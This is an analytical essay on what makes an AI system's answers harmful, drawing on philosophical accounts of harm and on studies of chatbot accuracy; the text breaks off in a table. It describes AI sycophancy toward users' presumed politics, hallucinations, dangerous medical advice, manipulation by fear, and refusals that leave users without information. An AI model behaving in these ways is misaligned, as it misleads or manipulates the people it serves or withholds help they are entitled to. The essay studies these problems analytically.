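# What Counts as Harm in AI-Generated Information

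## The question and five sample answers

Informational harm is harm that reaches a person through information, for example through a false belief or an unanswered question. Readers were making such complaints about newspapers, and patients about doctors, before computers existed. People now make them about AI systems too because, as Stray, Yang and colleagues observe in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), AI is becoming a primary source of information for a growing number of people.

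Whenever an assistant answers a question or refuses to, it leaves the user in some state of belief, judgement or access to information, called the informational outcome. The user may believe a false date, be more confident than the evidence allows, or have no idea where to look next. It is hard to say what makes such an outcome bad for someone, and people with different viewpoints who read the same answer often disagree about whether its outcome is bad at all.

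### Why a bad outcome needs an argument

In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg defines harm as the invasion of an interest. A person has an interest in something when she stands to gain or lose by how it turns out. Some interests, which Feinberg calls welfare interests, belong to practically everybody. Health and enough money to live on are welfare interests because they are means to almost any goal, and health is good for us even if we do not want it. Other interests, such as writing a book or raising a family, exist only because a particular person has made the thing a settled aim. This distinction explains why nobody needs a theory to call a broken leg an injury. It sets back a welfare interest, so it is bad for a clerk as well as a dancer.

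A false belief about the date of a medieval battle may not harm the person who holds it. A historian has a stake in the date, but someone who asked out of idle curiosity may not. Feinberg does not think that wanting something is enough to give a person an interest in it. A football fan with no money on the match may long for his team to win, but he usually has no interest, in Feinberg's sense, in the result, so his disappointment, though real, is not a harm.

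Feinberg rejects a rival theory that sharper judgement and a better character are in a person's interest whether or not he wants them. On that theory, an assistant that dulls someone's judgement harms him even if he loses no money and misses no diagnosis. Feinberg replies that a quality can be good *in* a person without being good *for* him, unless he already cares about having it. His main concern is moral character, and the argument may not carry over to belief. People rely on true beliefs for nearly everything they do, which makes accuracy somewhat like health. But nobody relies on every true belief, and a person with a false belief, unlike a person with a broken leg, does not know that anything is wrong.

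The gap matters in European law. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the official guidelines on the ban say the technique must plausibly cause a significant change in behaviour that leads to significant harm. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, says that systems using subliminal techniques to encourage people to give up smoking are unlikely to cause such harm. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) objects that the Act misses models that mislead because their output is fluent and seems trustworthy. The paper calls the result an epistemic harm, meaning one involving knowledge, belief and evidence. The Act's test concerns damage to health or finances, so both sides can describe the same answer correctly and still disagree about whether it caused harm.

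### Misled, manipulated or shut out

People usually apply the word "harmful" to three kinds of informational outcome. The most familiar is being misled. A misleading answer tends to produce a false belief, even if every sentence in it is true. Published classifications differ on when the harm occurs. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, defines the risk in two stages. First, incorrect or deceptive information can give users inaccurate beliefs and undermine their autonomy. Second, people who act on those beliefs can suffer physical, emotional or material harm. The codebook in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) includes information that gives people false perceptions in its category of "informational harms", without requiring that anyone act on those perceptions.

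Manipulation is influence that gets around or exploits a person's judgement. Its exact definition is disputed, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that researchers disagree about where it begins. The report's examples include criminals who use AI-generated content to trick people into sending money, and companion apps that foster psychological dependence and are optimised to keep users engaged. An assistant can also manipulate someone without lying, by frightening or flattering them.

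Loss of access means being unable to get accurate information that one could otherwise have had, which can happen when a model refuses to answer. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts a refusal to engage with a political question as a form of bias when the model has no valid reason for it under the company's rules. How much the refusal harms the user depends a good deal on whether she has anywhere else to ask.

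*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the core harm, which this list omits, is that plausible-sounding answers take the place of checking claims against evidence. On that account, a user may be harmed even when the answer is correct and the system isn't trying to manipulate her.

### Harm and wrong

Harming someone with an answer is different from wronging her. *Carving at the Joints* (Dunne and Kotsonis, 2024) defines harm as damage that makes someone worse off, and a wrong as the breach of a duty owed to someone. Either can occur without the other. Dunne and Kotsonis borrow an example from Feinberg's 1984 book, in which a trespasser enters private land but doesn't steal or damage anything. He has wronged the owner without harming anyone. In their own example, a restaurant with better food and more reasonable prices opens near an established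 one, and the older place closes. Its owner has been harmed, perhaps ruinously, but the newcomer has not wronged him, since nobody owed him customers. Dunne and Kotsonis also argue, more controversially, that harm and wrong can occur separately when the wrong concerns someone's standing as a knower.

The difference affects how the injured party may respond. In *Competition Wrongs*, a work of legal theory, Cornell (2020) explains that the victim of a wrong has standing to complain. She may resent what happened and demand an apology or compensation, while a bystander can only be indignant. Cornell also separates wronging somebody from acting wrongly. A tax evader, for example, may act wrongly without wronging anyone in particular.

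*Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis* examines the proposal, which appeals to some philosophers, that an act wrongs someone because it goes against one of their interests. The harmless trespass is an awkward case for this proposal because it is hard to say which interest the trespasser set back.

People make both complaints about AI systems and often treat them as the same. An assistant that truthfully tells diners that a new restaurant is better harms the owner of the old one without wronging anyone. A company that secretly tunes its assistant to favour one political party may wrong a user even if her mind was already made up and her beliefs do not change. A wrong also requires someone who owed the duty, and that person can be hard to identify. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) points out that a system may influence a user without any identifiable human intention behind that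 influence. In such a case nobody set out to mislead the user, but the developer may still have owed her some care.

### How answers vary

Two answers to the same question can differ in the facts they state. For example, one assistant might correctly date the Battle of Bannockburn to 1314, while another dates it to 1341.

They can also state only true facts but select different ones. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) call it selection bias when an answer omits one side's facts or arguments while presenting the other's. OpenAI has a similar category, asymmetric coverage, which applies only when a subject has several legitimate viewpoints and the user has not asked for just one side.

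Even when the facts and their selection are fixed, the framing can vary. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives two sentences about a speech. One says it was well received but included several controversial claims, and the other says it included several controversial claims but was well received. The information is identical, but the speaker comes off better in the second sentence. More deliberate framing can change people's decisions. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people decided whether to alter US defence spending while talking to a chatbot that was either neutral or framed its content in terms of particular values. The researchers controlled the content, yet people who talked to a value-framed chatbot changed their budget choices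 significantly relative to the neutral group. Some whose own values clashed with the frame instead held more firmly to their original preference. This is one experiment on one policy, but it shows that an audit of facts alone would miss the effects of framing.

Last, answers can differ in their value judgements, as when one says that defence spending ought to rise and another says it ought to fall. Evidence could settle a factual question, while the answer to a value question depends on what people care about. In Stray and colleagues' example, whether climate change is occurring is a factual question and whether to favour carbon taxes is a value question. Many conversations involve both kinds. Whether minimum wages reduce employment is a factual question, even if it is hard to answer, but people who ask it often also want help with the value question of whether it would be fair to accept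 some job losses in return for higher pay.

Some differences between answers reflect different viewpoints, but many come from factual errors, chance or software updates. A difference in viewpoint would remain even if both sides had the same evidence and made no mistakes. They might still, for example, weigh jobs against wages differently. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes an experiment from the position of an ordinary user, who controls neither the model version nor the tools behind the chat window. The researchers put the same 40 presidential actions and 15 hypothetical reforms to five chatbot configurations every day for 30 days. If a chatbot's score for one of those actions changes from one day to the next, the change does not reflect a new viewpoint.

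Wording can also create spurious disagreement. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that when politically loaded terms were swapped but the substance of a question stayed the same, models' answers moved towards the side whose vocabulary the question used. For some models, the direction of support reversed. Political assumptions built into a question had a similar effect on all seven models in the main analysis. So a user with no settled view who repeats a phrase from last night's news may get the answer a partisan would get.

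Fu and colleagues separated what a user thinks from what her group supposedly thinks. They gave 13 models short news items that contained evidence for both the left and the right, and asked for a commentary. Some prompts also included a first-person opinion, some a description of the user's political type, and some both. A panel of three language models then judged the responses. The share of responses that left out one side's facts or arguments rose from 9% to 28% when the prompt stated an opinion, and to 20% when it only described the user.

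When a user described as a "Committed Conservative" voiced a left-leaning opinion, two of the models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, shifted almost seven points to the right on a scale from −10 to +10, following the stereotype and ignoring what the user had said. The exact size of the shift is uncertain because the judges agreed less with one another on prompts where the description and the opinion conflicted. The prompts also asked outright for an opinion, which many real users do not. Still, an assistant that tailors its answers in this way is responding to a guess about the user's viewpoint that can be wrong.

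### Five answers and five views

Five invented cases bring these distinctions down to the level of single conversations.

In *the wrong date*, a user asks an assistant for the date of a battle and gets the wrong year. She never relies on the answer. She writes nothing about it, tells nobody, and soon stops thinking about the battle.

In *the one-sided safety summary*, a user asks whether a dietary supplement is safe. The assistant accurately reports the studies that found no danger but mentions no others.

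In *The frightened patient*, a woman hesitates over a vaccine that would benefit her. The assistant tells her nothing false but plays on her fear of dying alone to get her to accept it.

In *the refused question*, a user asks how abortion law differs between American states. The assistant declines to explain, and the user gives up.

*The two minimum-wage answers* go to users with opposite politics who both ask whether minimum wages reduce employment. Each answer describes real studies, but only those that support that user's side.

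Someone who calls one of these outcomes harmful may hold any of five views. The first is that an answer harms a person only if it leaves her worse off than she would have been in some baseline situation, such as getting a better answer or none. The second is that a false belief, or confidence that the evidence does not support, is itself a harm, whatever its later effects. The third is that harm depends on how the person came to hold the belief, and occurs whenever the influence bypassed or exploited her judgement. The fourth is that people are entitled to know certain things, and that withholding this knowledge harms them. The fifth is that the harm lies in unequal treatment, when an assistant treats one viewpoint less fairly than opposing ones.

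## Harm as being left worse off

Most people who ask an assistant a question plan to use the answer. A man asks whether two medicines are safe together because he is about to take them. A tenant asks whether her landlord can keep her deposit because she has to decide whether to fight for it. On the welfare view, an answer is good or bad for someone because of how it affects her life. It harms her if it leaves her worse off, so even a very inaccurate answer harms nobody if it makes no difference to how anyone's life goes.

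Defining harm as being left worse off explains why a wrong dose is more serious than a wrong date, although both are equally false. It also lets us weigh an assistant's mistakes against the help it gives, since both affect how well people's lives go. Under this definition, a person who calls an answer about immigration harmful has to show whose life it made worse and how, not just that he disagrees with it.

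On this view, harm can also occur when nobody is to blame. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, warns that we are more likely to call an act harmful when we think it is wrong or badly intended. He cites the philosopher Ben Bradley, who points out that a falling boulder injures the person underneath in the same way whether or not somebody pushed it. Similarly, a false claim about a drug does the same damage to a patient's liver whether it came from a software fault or a saboteur.

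### Accounts of being worse off

Hanna defends the most widely discussed version of the idea, the counterfactual comparative account. It holds that an event is overall harmful for someone if and only if it "makes things go worse for the subject, on the whole" than they would otherwise have gone. More formally, we compare how well off the person is as a result of the event with how well off they are in the closest possible world where it does not occur, meaning the situation most like the real one but without the event. Suppose an assistant tells a man with kidney disease that a painkiller is safe for him, and he takes it and falls ill. On this account, the answer harmed him because without it he would have asked a pharmacist and taken something else.

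Being harmed in one respect is different from being left worse off overall. Life-saving surgery is harmful in that it is invasive, but it is beneficial overall. Philosophers call harm in one respect *pro tanto* harm. An answer that frightens a patient into seeing a doctor in time may do her *pro tanto* harm and still leave her much better off overall.

Feinberg defines harm as a setback to a person's interests. He thinks that, in the usual legal sense, only human beings can invade an interest, alone or in groups and organisations. An earthquake harms people only in the ordinary sense of the word. An AI assistant's error would therefore count as a harm in law only if we could trace it to a person or a company.

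A setback also has to be measured from some starting point. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, argues for a historical baseline, where harm makes a person worse off than she was before. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, offers a counterexample. If someone stops a surgeon from curing your blindness, your sight is no worse than it was before, but that person has plainly harmed you.

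The philosopher Seana Shiffrin rejects both comparisons. In *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, Shiffrin (2012) argues that preventing or relieving harm seems to matter more morally than providing a comparable benefit, and often more than providing a greater one, whereas standard accounts treat harm and benefit as mirror images. Her alternative, as Rabenberg (2015) reports it in *Harm*, is that a harm is a condition so foreign to a person that it opens "a substantial clash or a severe gulf" between that condition and the person's will. A woman who acted on bad financial advice and now cannot leave a job she hates might be in such a condition, and we don't need to know what she would have done without the advice to see this.

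Rabenberg thinks this view gets several cases wrong. Mice probably have no will, but people can harm them. If I break your arm while you are unconscious and restore it before you wake, I have harmed you without any clash with your will. He also considers a broader version, on which harm is simply being in a bad state, and objects that a genius whose brain injury leaves him with average intelligence is not badly off, though the injury surely harmed him. Similarly, an AI assistant may mislead an expert who still knows more about the subject than almost anyone, and it is hard to explain what she has lost without comparing her with how she was or would have been.

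### Worse off than what?

Suppose a user has to decide whether a symptom needs a doctor. She would make a sound decision 60% of the time without the assistant, 70% with the answer it gives her, and 90% with the best answer it could have given. If a sound decision is worth 1 to her and an unsound one 0, her expected welfare is 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 respectively. The answer she gets is therefore a benefit of 0.1 compared with no assistant, but a harm of 0.2 compared with the best answer.

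The company that made the assistant and a critic of the company could agree on all three figures and still disagree about whether the answer harmed her. Northcott's explanation is that harm is always relative to a contrast, so the same event can harm a person relative to one alternative but not another. Once we fix the alternative, whether she was harmed is as objective as any other claim about what would have happened. Northcott leaves the choice of the relevant alternative to context. Someone who lives happily in one country would not usually say she was harmed just because she would have been happier in another. A user has a better case for the 90% baseline if the assistant could easily have given the better answer than if nobody yet knows how to build a system that would.

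Hanna's formula uses what would really have happened otherwise as the basis for comparison, which can be unhelpful when applied to assistants. If the assistant had not produced this exact answer, it would probably have produced a similar one, worth about 0.7. On a strict reading, then, hardly any single answer harms or benefits anyone, and the interesting comparison is between having the assistant and not having it.

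Averages can also hide harm to individuals. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another treatment cures 80% and kills 20%, so the survival rate is the same. The first treatment harms nobody, but the second harms 10% of the patients who take it, because half of the 20% it kills would have survived untreated.

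The rise from 60% to 70% could hide the same thing. Among 100 users, one assistant might correct ten who would have decided badly, without changing anyone else's decision. Another might correct 25 and mislead 15 who would have decided well alone. Richens and colleagues prove that the gain in expected welfare over a default action equals expected benefit minus expected harm, which is 0.10 in both cases (0.10 − 0 and 0.25 − 0.15). Someone who cares only about the total will be indifferent between the two assistants. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare suggest that much of rational decision theory rests on this conception, which puts harm and benefit on a single scale.

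Richens and colleagues account for people who give harm extra weight. They multiply the harm in each outcome by a number λ, which represents aversion to harm, and subtract the result from the outcome's value. When λ is zero the two assistants tie, and when it is positive the one that misleads nobody scores higher. This expresses numerically something close to Shiffrin's claim that harms and benefits are not symmetrical, although it keeps the comparison she wants to drop.

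### The same false answer from somewhere else

A man asks an assistant whether he can take a herbal remedy with his blood thinner. The assistant wrongly tells him that he can, and he has a serious bleed that night. If it had declined to answer, he would have read the same false claim on a popular health website and had the same bleed. On the counterfactual comparative account, the assistant's answer did not harm him, because he would have been no better off without it.

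Philosophers call this the preemption problem, because one event brings about a bad result before another can. In Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. Immerman notes in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* that the problem has led some philosophers to give up the account of harm as being left worse off, and Bradley to suggest doing without the notion of harm in moral theory. The problem is also a practical one for AI systems. If several companies train assistants on the same unreliable web pages, and the assistants repeat the same error, each company can say that its users would have heard it from a rival.

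Hanna accepts that the heart attack was not overall harmful, provided it was no more painful than the cannonball would have been. But he thinks it was pro tanto harmful, because it belongs to a group of events that together deprived Batman of the rest of his life. Likewise, the assistant and the website together harmed the man who bled, even if neither made a difference alone. I find this fairly convincing as far as it goes, because the man has strong reason to wish that neither source had been wrong, even though he has little reason to wish that only the assistant had stayed silent.

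Hanna has more trouble with a case invented by the philosopher Alastair Norcross, in which the basketball coach Bobby Knight chokes a philosopher in a rage. Without his anger-management classes, Knight would have dismembered the man, but it would be absurd to conclude that the choking did the man good. Hanna responds by treating free acts differently from other events. We should compare the choking with what would have happened if Knight had not freely done anything of that type, and we identify the type by his most fundamental intention, which was to hurt the man. This approach suits the case of a company that has its assistant exaggerate what a product can do and would otherwise have had it exaggerate more. It is harder to apply to an assistant's honest mistake, since there may be no intention behind the mistake to classify.

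Immerman objects that if Knight had not meant to hurt the philosopher, he might have tried to improve the philosopher's character by hitting him with a baseball bat. Immerman proposes instead that you harm someone if and only if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing. This also avoids counting a smaller benefit as a harm. If I cheer up a sad friend with kind words when I would otherwise have bought her dinner, I have not harmed her, even though dinner would have cheered her up more. Similarly, an answer that raises a user from 60% to 70% does not harm her merely because the assistant would otherwise have given a better one.

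But the formula alone does not show that the man who bled was harmed, because he would have gone to the website if the assistant had done nothing. Shiffrin writes that killing an innocent person is harmful and wrong even if someone else would have killed that person immediately afterwards. She identifies harm with the victim's condition rather than with a comparison, so on her view it does not matter that the man would have gone to the website.

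### Default utilities and default actions

We can keep the comparison and still say that the assistant harmed him if we drop the assumption that a cause must change the final result. *What it means for an event to harm* describes a causal account, on which an event harms a person if it causes her to be worse off, and notes that this account has recently been getting more attention. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, turn it into a formal definition. They represent a situation as a set of variables, with equations for how each depends on the others. To test whether one event caused another, they remove the first while holding some other facts as they actually were. In the blood-thinner case, the website did not mislead the man, because he never opened it. If we hold that fact fixed and take away the assistant's answer, he doesn't bleed. So the answer caused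 the bleed, even though he would have bled anyway.

Their definition has two conditions for harm and another for what they call strict harm:

- H1: the outcome is worse for the person than a default utility, which is a level of welfare chosen to suit the context.
- H2: doing what the agent did, and not some alternative, caused this outcome and not a better one.
- H3 (for strict harm): the alternative would not in fact have left the person even worse off.

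The last condition distinguishes injuries that prevented a worse one from those that didn't. In the paper's example, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence and injures its passenger, Bob, but it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and hurt him more. If those were the only options, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he could have avoided both collisions. If he is right, and we add that option to the model, the harm is strict. Bob and the manufacturer therefore disagree about which options the car had, and the definition doesn't settle that.

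Whether an answer counts as harm depends largely on the default utility. The figures from the earlier example can be read as levels of welfare. If the default is the 0.6 that the user could manage alone, an answer worth 0.7 does not meet H1 and so is not a harm. If the default is 0.8, perhaps because a competent pharmacist would achieve that for her, the same answer meets H1. It also meets H2, since the assistant could have given an answer worth 0.9.

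Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default. They note that a waiter in the United States loses something he can normally count on when a customer leaves no tip, while a waiter in much of Europe does not. They also imagine a patient who dies because a system that reads brain scans better than doctors do overall missed an operable tumour that a human would probably have caught. The patient's family judges the harm by comparison with what a human reader would have seen. The hospital says that using the system was the best policy, and that the death should be compared only with what could have happened under that policy. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default, and see their definition's ability to express it as an advantage.

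Richens and colleagues also use a default, but theirs is an action, such as giving a placebo or following standard clinical practice. They ask how the person would have fared had the agent taken that action, so an agent who does take it never does any harm. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor can follow the guidelines and prescribe a drug to which the patient has a rare allergic reaction. The prescription clearly harmed the patient, but if following the guidelines is the default action, the definition implies that it did not. The same problem arises when an AI assistant accurately repeats the official leaflet to a patient with that allergy. A default action seems better suited to asking whether the developer should have done something else, while a default utility seems better suited to asking what happened to the patient.

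### A false belief that changes nothing

None of these accounts defines what it is to be well off. This is deliberate, since Rabenberg, following Bradley, thinks a theory of harm should not presuppose any particular theory of well-being. We can leave the question open for the man with the bleed, because a serious bleed is bad for him on any plausible theory, but not for the user who got the wrong date and never relied on it.

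Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not pain. The wrong date felt like the right one, so on their view it did no harm. The standard objection comes from Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that would give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank, convinced that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. A hedonist has to count this as no worse than really doing those things, and Nozick expected most of us to refuse to plug in.

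Shelly Kagan makes a similar point with a simpler example, a deceived businessman. He dies content, falsely believing that his family loves him, his community respects him and his business is thriving. On a desire-based theory his life went badly, because he wanted to be loved and not merely to feel loved. The user who asked about the battle likewise wanted the real date and did not get it, so a generous desire theorist might count a very small loss. Feinberg probably would not, since he does not think that merely wanting something gives a person a stake in it.

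Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good for us whether or not we want or enjoy them. If the list includes every piece of knowledge, the wrong date left the user slightly worse off. A theorist who lists only important knowledge can deny that the date left the user worse off at all.

The two famous examples give less support than they seem to for the claim that the user with the wrong date is harmed, because the people in them lack much more than a true belief. The person in the machine writes no novel and has no friend. The businessman's family does not love him, and telling him so would not change that. To find out whether a false belief is bad for someone in itself, we would need to compare two lives that differ only in that belief. The case of the wrong date comes close to this, and the sense that something has gone badly for the person is much weaker there.

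### Chatbots and medical decisions

A recent trial shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK medical scenarios to treat as if they were happening at home. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

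When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The gap arose partly in the conversations. In 16 of the 30 that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answers.

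Whether the chatbots left people worse off depends on the comparison. Users did much worse than the model did on its own with the full scenario, but better than guessing among the five courses of action, which would be right 20% of the time. Under the counterfactual account, the relevant comparison is with the control group, which shows what people would have done without a chatbot. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than chatbot users, but the two groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do.

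Bean and colleagues conclude on their project page that we are better off using online searches or our own judgement, and the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) also presents the result as a warning. On the welfare view, this conclusion is too strong. Naming the condition matters mainly because it helps a person act well, and the trial found no clear difference in the actions participants chose. It also didn't measure anyone's health, because the patients were imaginary.

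An unchanged average can hide harm to individuals. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. If the second had been a real patient who would otherwise have called an ambulance, following that advice might have killed him, and correct advice to someone else would not have made up for it.

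All three models date from 2024, and companies have since released much more capable ones, so the figures may be a poor guide to how people would do with a current assistant. The gap between the information a model can provide and what a worried person gets out of it may persist, but only a new trial could show whether it has narrowed.

### The five sample answers

On the welfare view, *the wrong date* harmed the user only trivially, if at all. *The one-sided safety summary* did no harm if the supplement is safe for the user, since she lost nothing by not hearing about the other studies. But if the supplement is dangerous for people with her liver condition, and she would have avoided it had she known, the summary harmed her badly even though its sentences were accurate.

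*The frightened patient* is better off overall. Her fear was a pro tanto harm, but the vaccine benefits her, and without the pressure she might not have had it. Her case is like that of someone whose rescuer breaks her arm while pulling her to safety. A defender of the welfare view can regret the method, especially if it leaves her afraid of hospitals, but cannot say that it harmed her overall.

In *the refused question*, whether the refusal left the user worse off depends largely on why they asked. A woman who needed to know where she could lawfully get an abortion, and who lost two weeks because she gave up, is much worse off than if the assistant had explained, while a student who was just curious is not. Some philosophers would add that merely failing to help a person does not harm her.

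*The two minimum-wage answers* probably leave both users about as well off as before, unless one of them runs a café and is deciding how many people to hire. Any serious harm is likely to fall on other people. If thousands of voters get answers like these and a worse wage policy results, low-paid workers could lose income or jobs. No single answer would have changed the policy, so the simple counterfactual account implies that none of them harmed those workers. A defender of the welfare view needs something like Hanna's group of events to say that the answers together harmed them.

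## Harm as being misled

On the second view, an answer harms a person if it leaves her beliefs less accurate, whether or not she acts on them. The user who got the wrong date for a battle lost almost nothing on the welfare view, but on this view she was harmed, because she wanted to know the date and came away believing something false.

The best-known basis for this view is veritism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999). Veritism judges practices such as science, trials and teaching by whether they lead people to true beliefs and away from error and ignorance. It is a theory of what makes an information practice good, so turning it into a theory of harm requires the further claim that worse beliefs are bad for the believer. The case of the deceived businessman left open whether worse beliefs lower a person's well-being. A defender of the second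 view can say that the person is worse off as a knower either way, and that this matters in its own right.

People who discover that a source misled them usually object before they have worked out whether it left them worse off, and the second view explains why. This view is also easier to apply than the welfare view. We can show that a false answer about a drug misled a patient if we know the facts and what he believed before and after the answer, but to show that it damaged his health, we have to know what he would have done without it.

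### Measuring error in belief

Beliefs come in degrees, so a measure of error must account for confidence. The usual measure is squared error, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for scoring weather forecasts. A claim has the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and the error is the square of the difference between that value and the person's credence. The score ranges from 0, when the person is certain and right, to 1, when they are certain and wrong.

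Suppose the supplement in *the one-sided safety summary* is dangerous, and the summary raises the user's credence that it is safe from 0.4 to 0.8. Her inaccuracy quadruples from 0.16 to 0.64, although every sentence she read was true.

Squaring the error matters because the simpler measure Goldman used, on which a belief is as good as the credence it gives to the truth, rewards overconfidence. If the evidence makes a claim 70% likely, someone with a credence of 0.7 has an expected error of 0.42 on the simple measure, while someone certain of the claim has an expected error of 0.30. With squared error the figures are 0.21 and 0.30, so people do best by matching their credence to the evidence. A company that trained an assistant to minimise its users' simple error would be training it to make them certain of whatever was most likely.

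A further difficulty is that a one-sided summary can make a user's belief more accurate by luck. If the supplement turns out to be safe, the same summary cuts her inaccuracy from 0.36 to 0.04 and seems to have done her good. Most people who hold the second view would resist that conclusion, so they count unsupported confidence as a harm alongside false belief. They can compare her credence with what the whole evidence supports. If all the studies together make it 30% likely that the supplement is safe, her new credence of 0.8 has an expected inaccuracy of 0.46, compared with 0.22 for her original 0.4. By that standard, the summary was bad for her whether or not the supplement is safe.

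*Beyond Accuracy* argues that improving a system's accuracy can increase the harm it does, because people then trust it blindly. The same arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time and its users believe each answer with a credence of 0.8. Their expected inaccuracy is 0.16. If a new version is right 83% of the time but its users become certain of everything it tells them, their expected inaccuracy rises to 0.17, so their beliefs are slightly worse even though the answers are better. A veritist can accept that the new version does more harm, since she judges it by the beliefs its users end up with.

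### Lies, bullshit and careless speech

Most ordinary words for speech that leaves people with false beliefs describe the speaker's state of mind. To lie is, roughly, to state something you believe to be false. Jennifer Saul, in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), contrasts lying with misleading, which is conveying something false without stating it. In one of her cases, a host who has cooked with peanut oil tells a guest with a deadly peanut allergy that he didn't put any peanuts in the meal. He has not lied, but the guest may still die, and Saul doubts that his careful wording makes the act any better.

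Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* describes the bullshitter as a speaker who does not care whether what he says is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, he hides only his indifference, and some of what he says may happen to be right.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell introduced the term "careless speech" in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024) to describe output that sounds plausible and confident but contains subtle inaccuracies, misleading references or oversimplifications. They worry less about any single answer than about the gradual damage to shared knowledge when millions of people rely on such output.

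Whether an assistant can lie is unclear, because researchers disagree about whether language models believe anything. It can certainly mislead, since misleading someone can be accidental. Whether it produces bullshit is more debatable. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that the label fits at least in a soft sense that requires no intention to deceive. However, developers now train their models to avoid factual errors, which at least imitates concern for the truth. But Kalai and colleagues, in OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), say that training and testing still reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. A student who fills in every blank because wrong answers lose no marks is fairly close to Frankfurt's bullshitter. Careless speech is the category that fits most easily, because we can recognise it from the text alone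 and then ask whether the company took enough care.

AI output that is plausible but false or invented is usually called hallucination. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy*, argues that hallucination differs from human misinformation because nobody chose the falsehood. For example, Google's AI Overview presented as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers. Other cases did more damage. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the dispute ended in a legal ruling. *Beyond Accuracy* describes a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT what it knew about him and received a false story that he had murdered his children.

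On the second view, a hallucination harms only those who believe it. The Norwegian knew that the story was false, so it did not mislead him, though it might have misled a neighbour who typed in his name. His complaint is about his reputation, which veritism does little to address. As with the falling boulder, intention makes no difference to the harm, though it may affect whether anyone wronged the neighbour.

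### A standard for truthful AI

*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods" regardless of intent. These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, when the system could feasibly have known this. Human law is more lenient. It punishes fraud and perjury but leaves most casual untruths alone, partly because policing them would be intolerable. Evans and colleagues thought society could hold machines to a higher standard with fewer drawbacks, and they imagined institutions that would test systems before release and rule on disputed statements afterwards. They also recognized the risk that whoever controlled such an institution could use it to enforce their own errors or politics.

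The one-sided safety summary contains no false statements, so a ban on them would not rule it out. The paper's answer is that people could ask a reliably truthful system follow-up questions. If the user asked whether the summary had left out anything that would change her mind, the assistant would have to admit that it had. The solution is ingenious, but it helps only people who already suspect something is missing.

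No institution seems to have that general remit. According to *Beyond Accuracy*, data-protection authorities in Britain, Belgium and Sweden have made accuracy central to their guidance on AI, and companies advertise their models' accuracy when they launch them. But data-protection law covers only information about identifiable people, so it gives the Norwegian grounds for complaint but doesn't help someone who has read a false claim about a supplement. Organisations with a stake in the result, including news publishers, have done much of the independent checking.

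### How journalists rated news answers

The largest such check is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", and were not chosen to provoke errors. Each prompt included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI systems from their sites lifted the blocks for the test.

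Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They marked each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on each criterion. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader, and the other criteria used a similar test of material effect.

| Criterion | What the journalists looked for | Answers with a significant problem |
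|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Claims that the cited source does not support, or no direct source at all | 31% |
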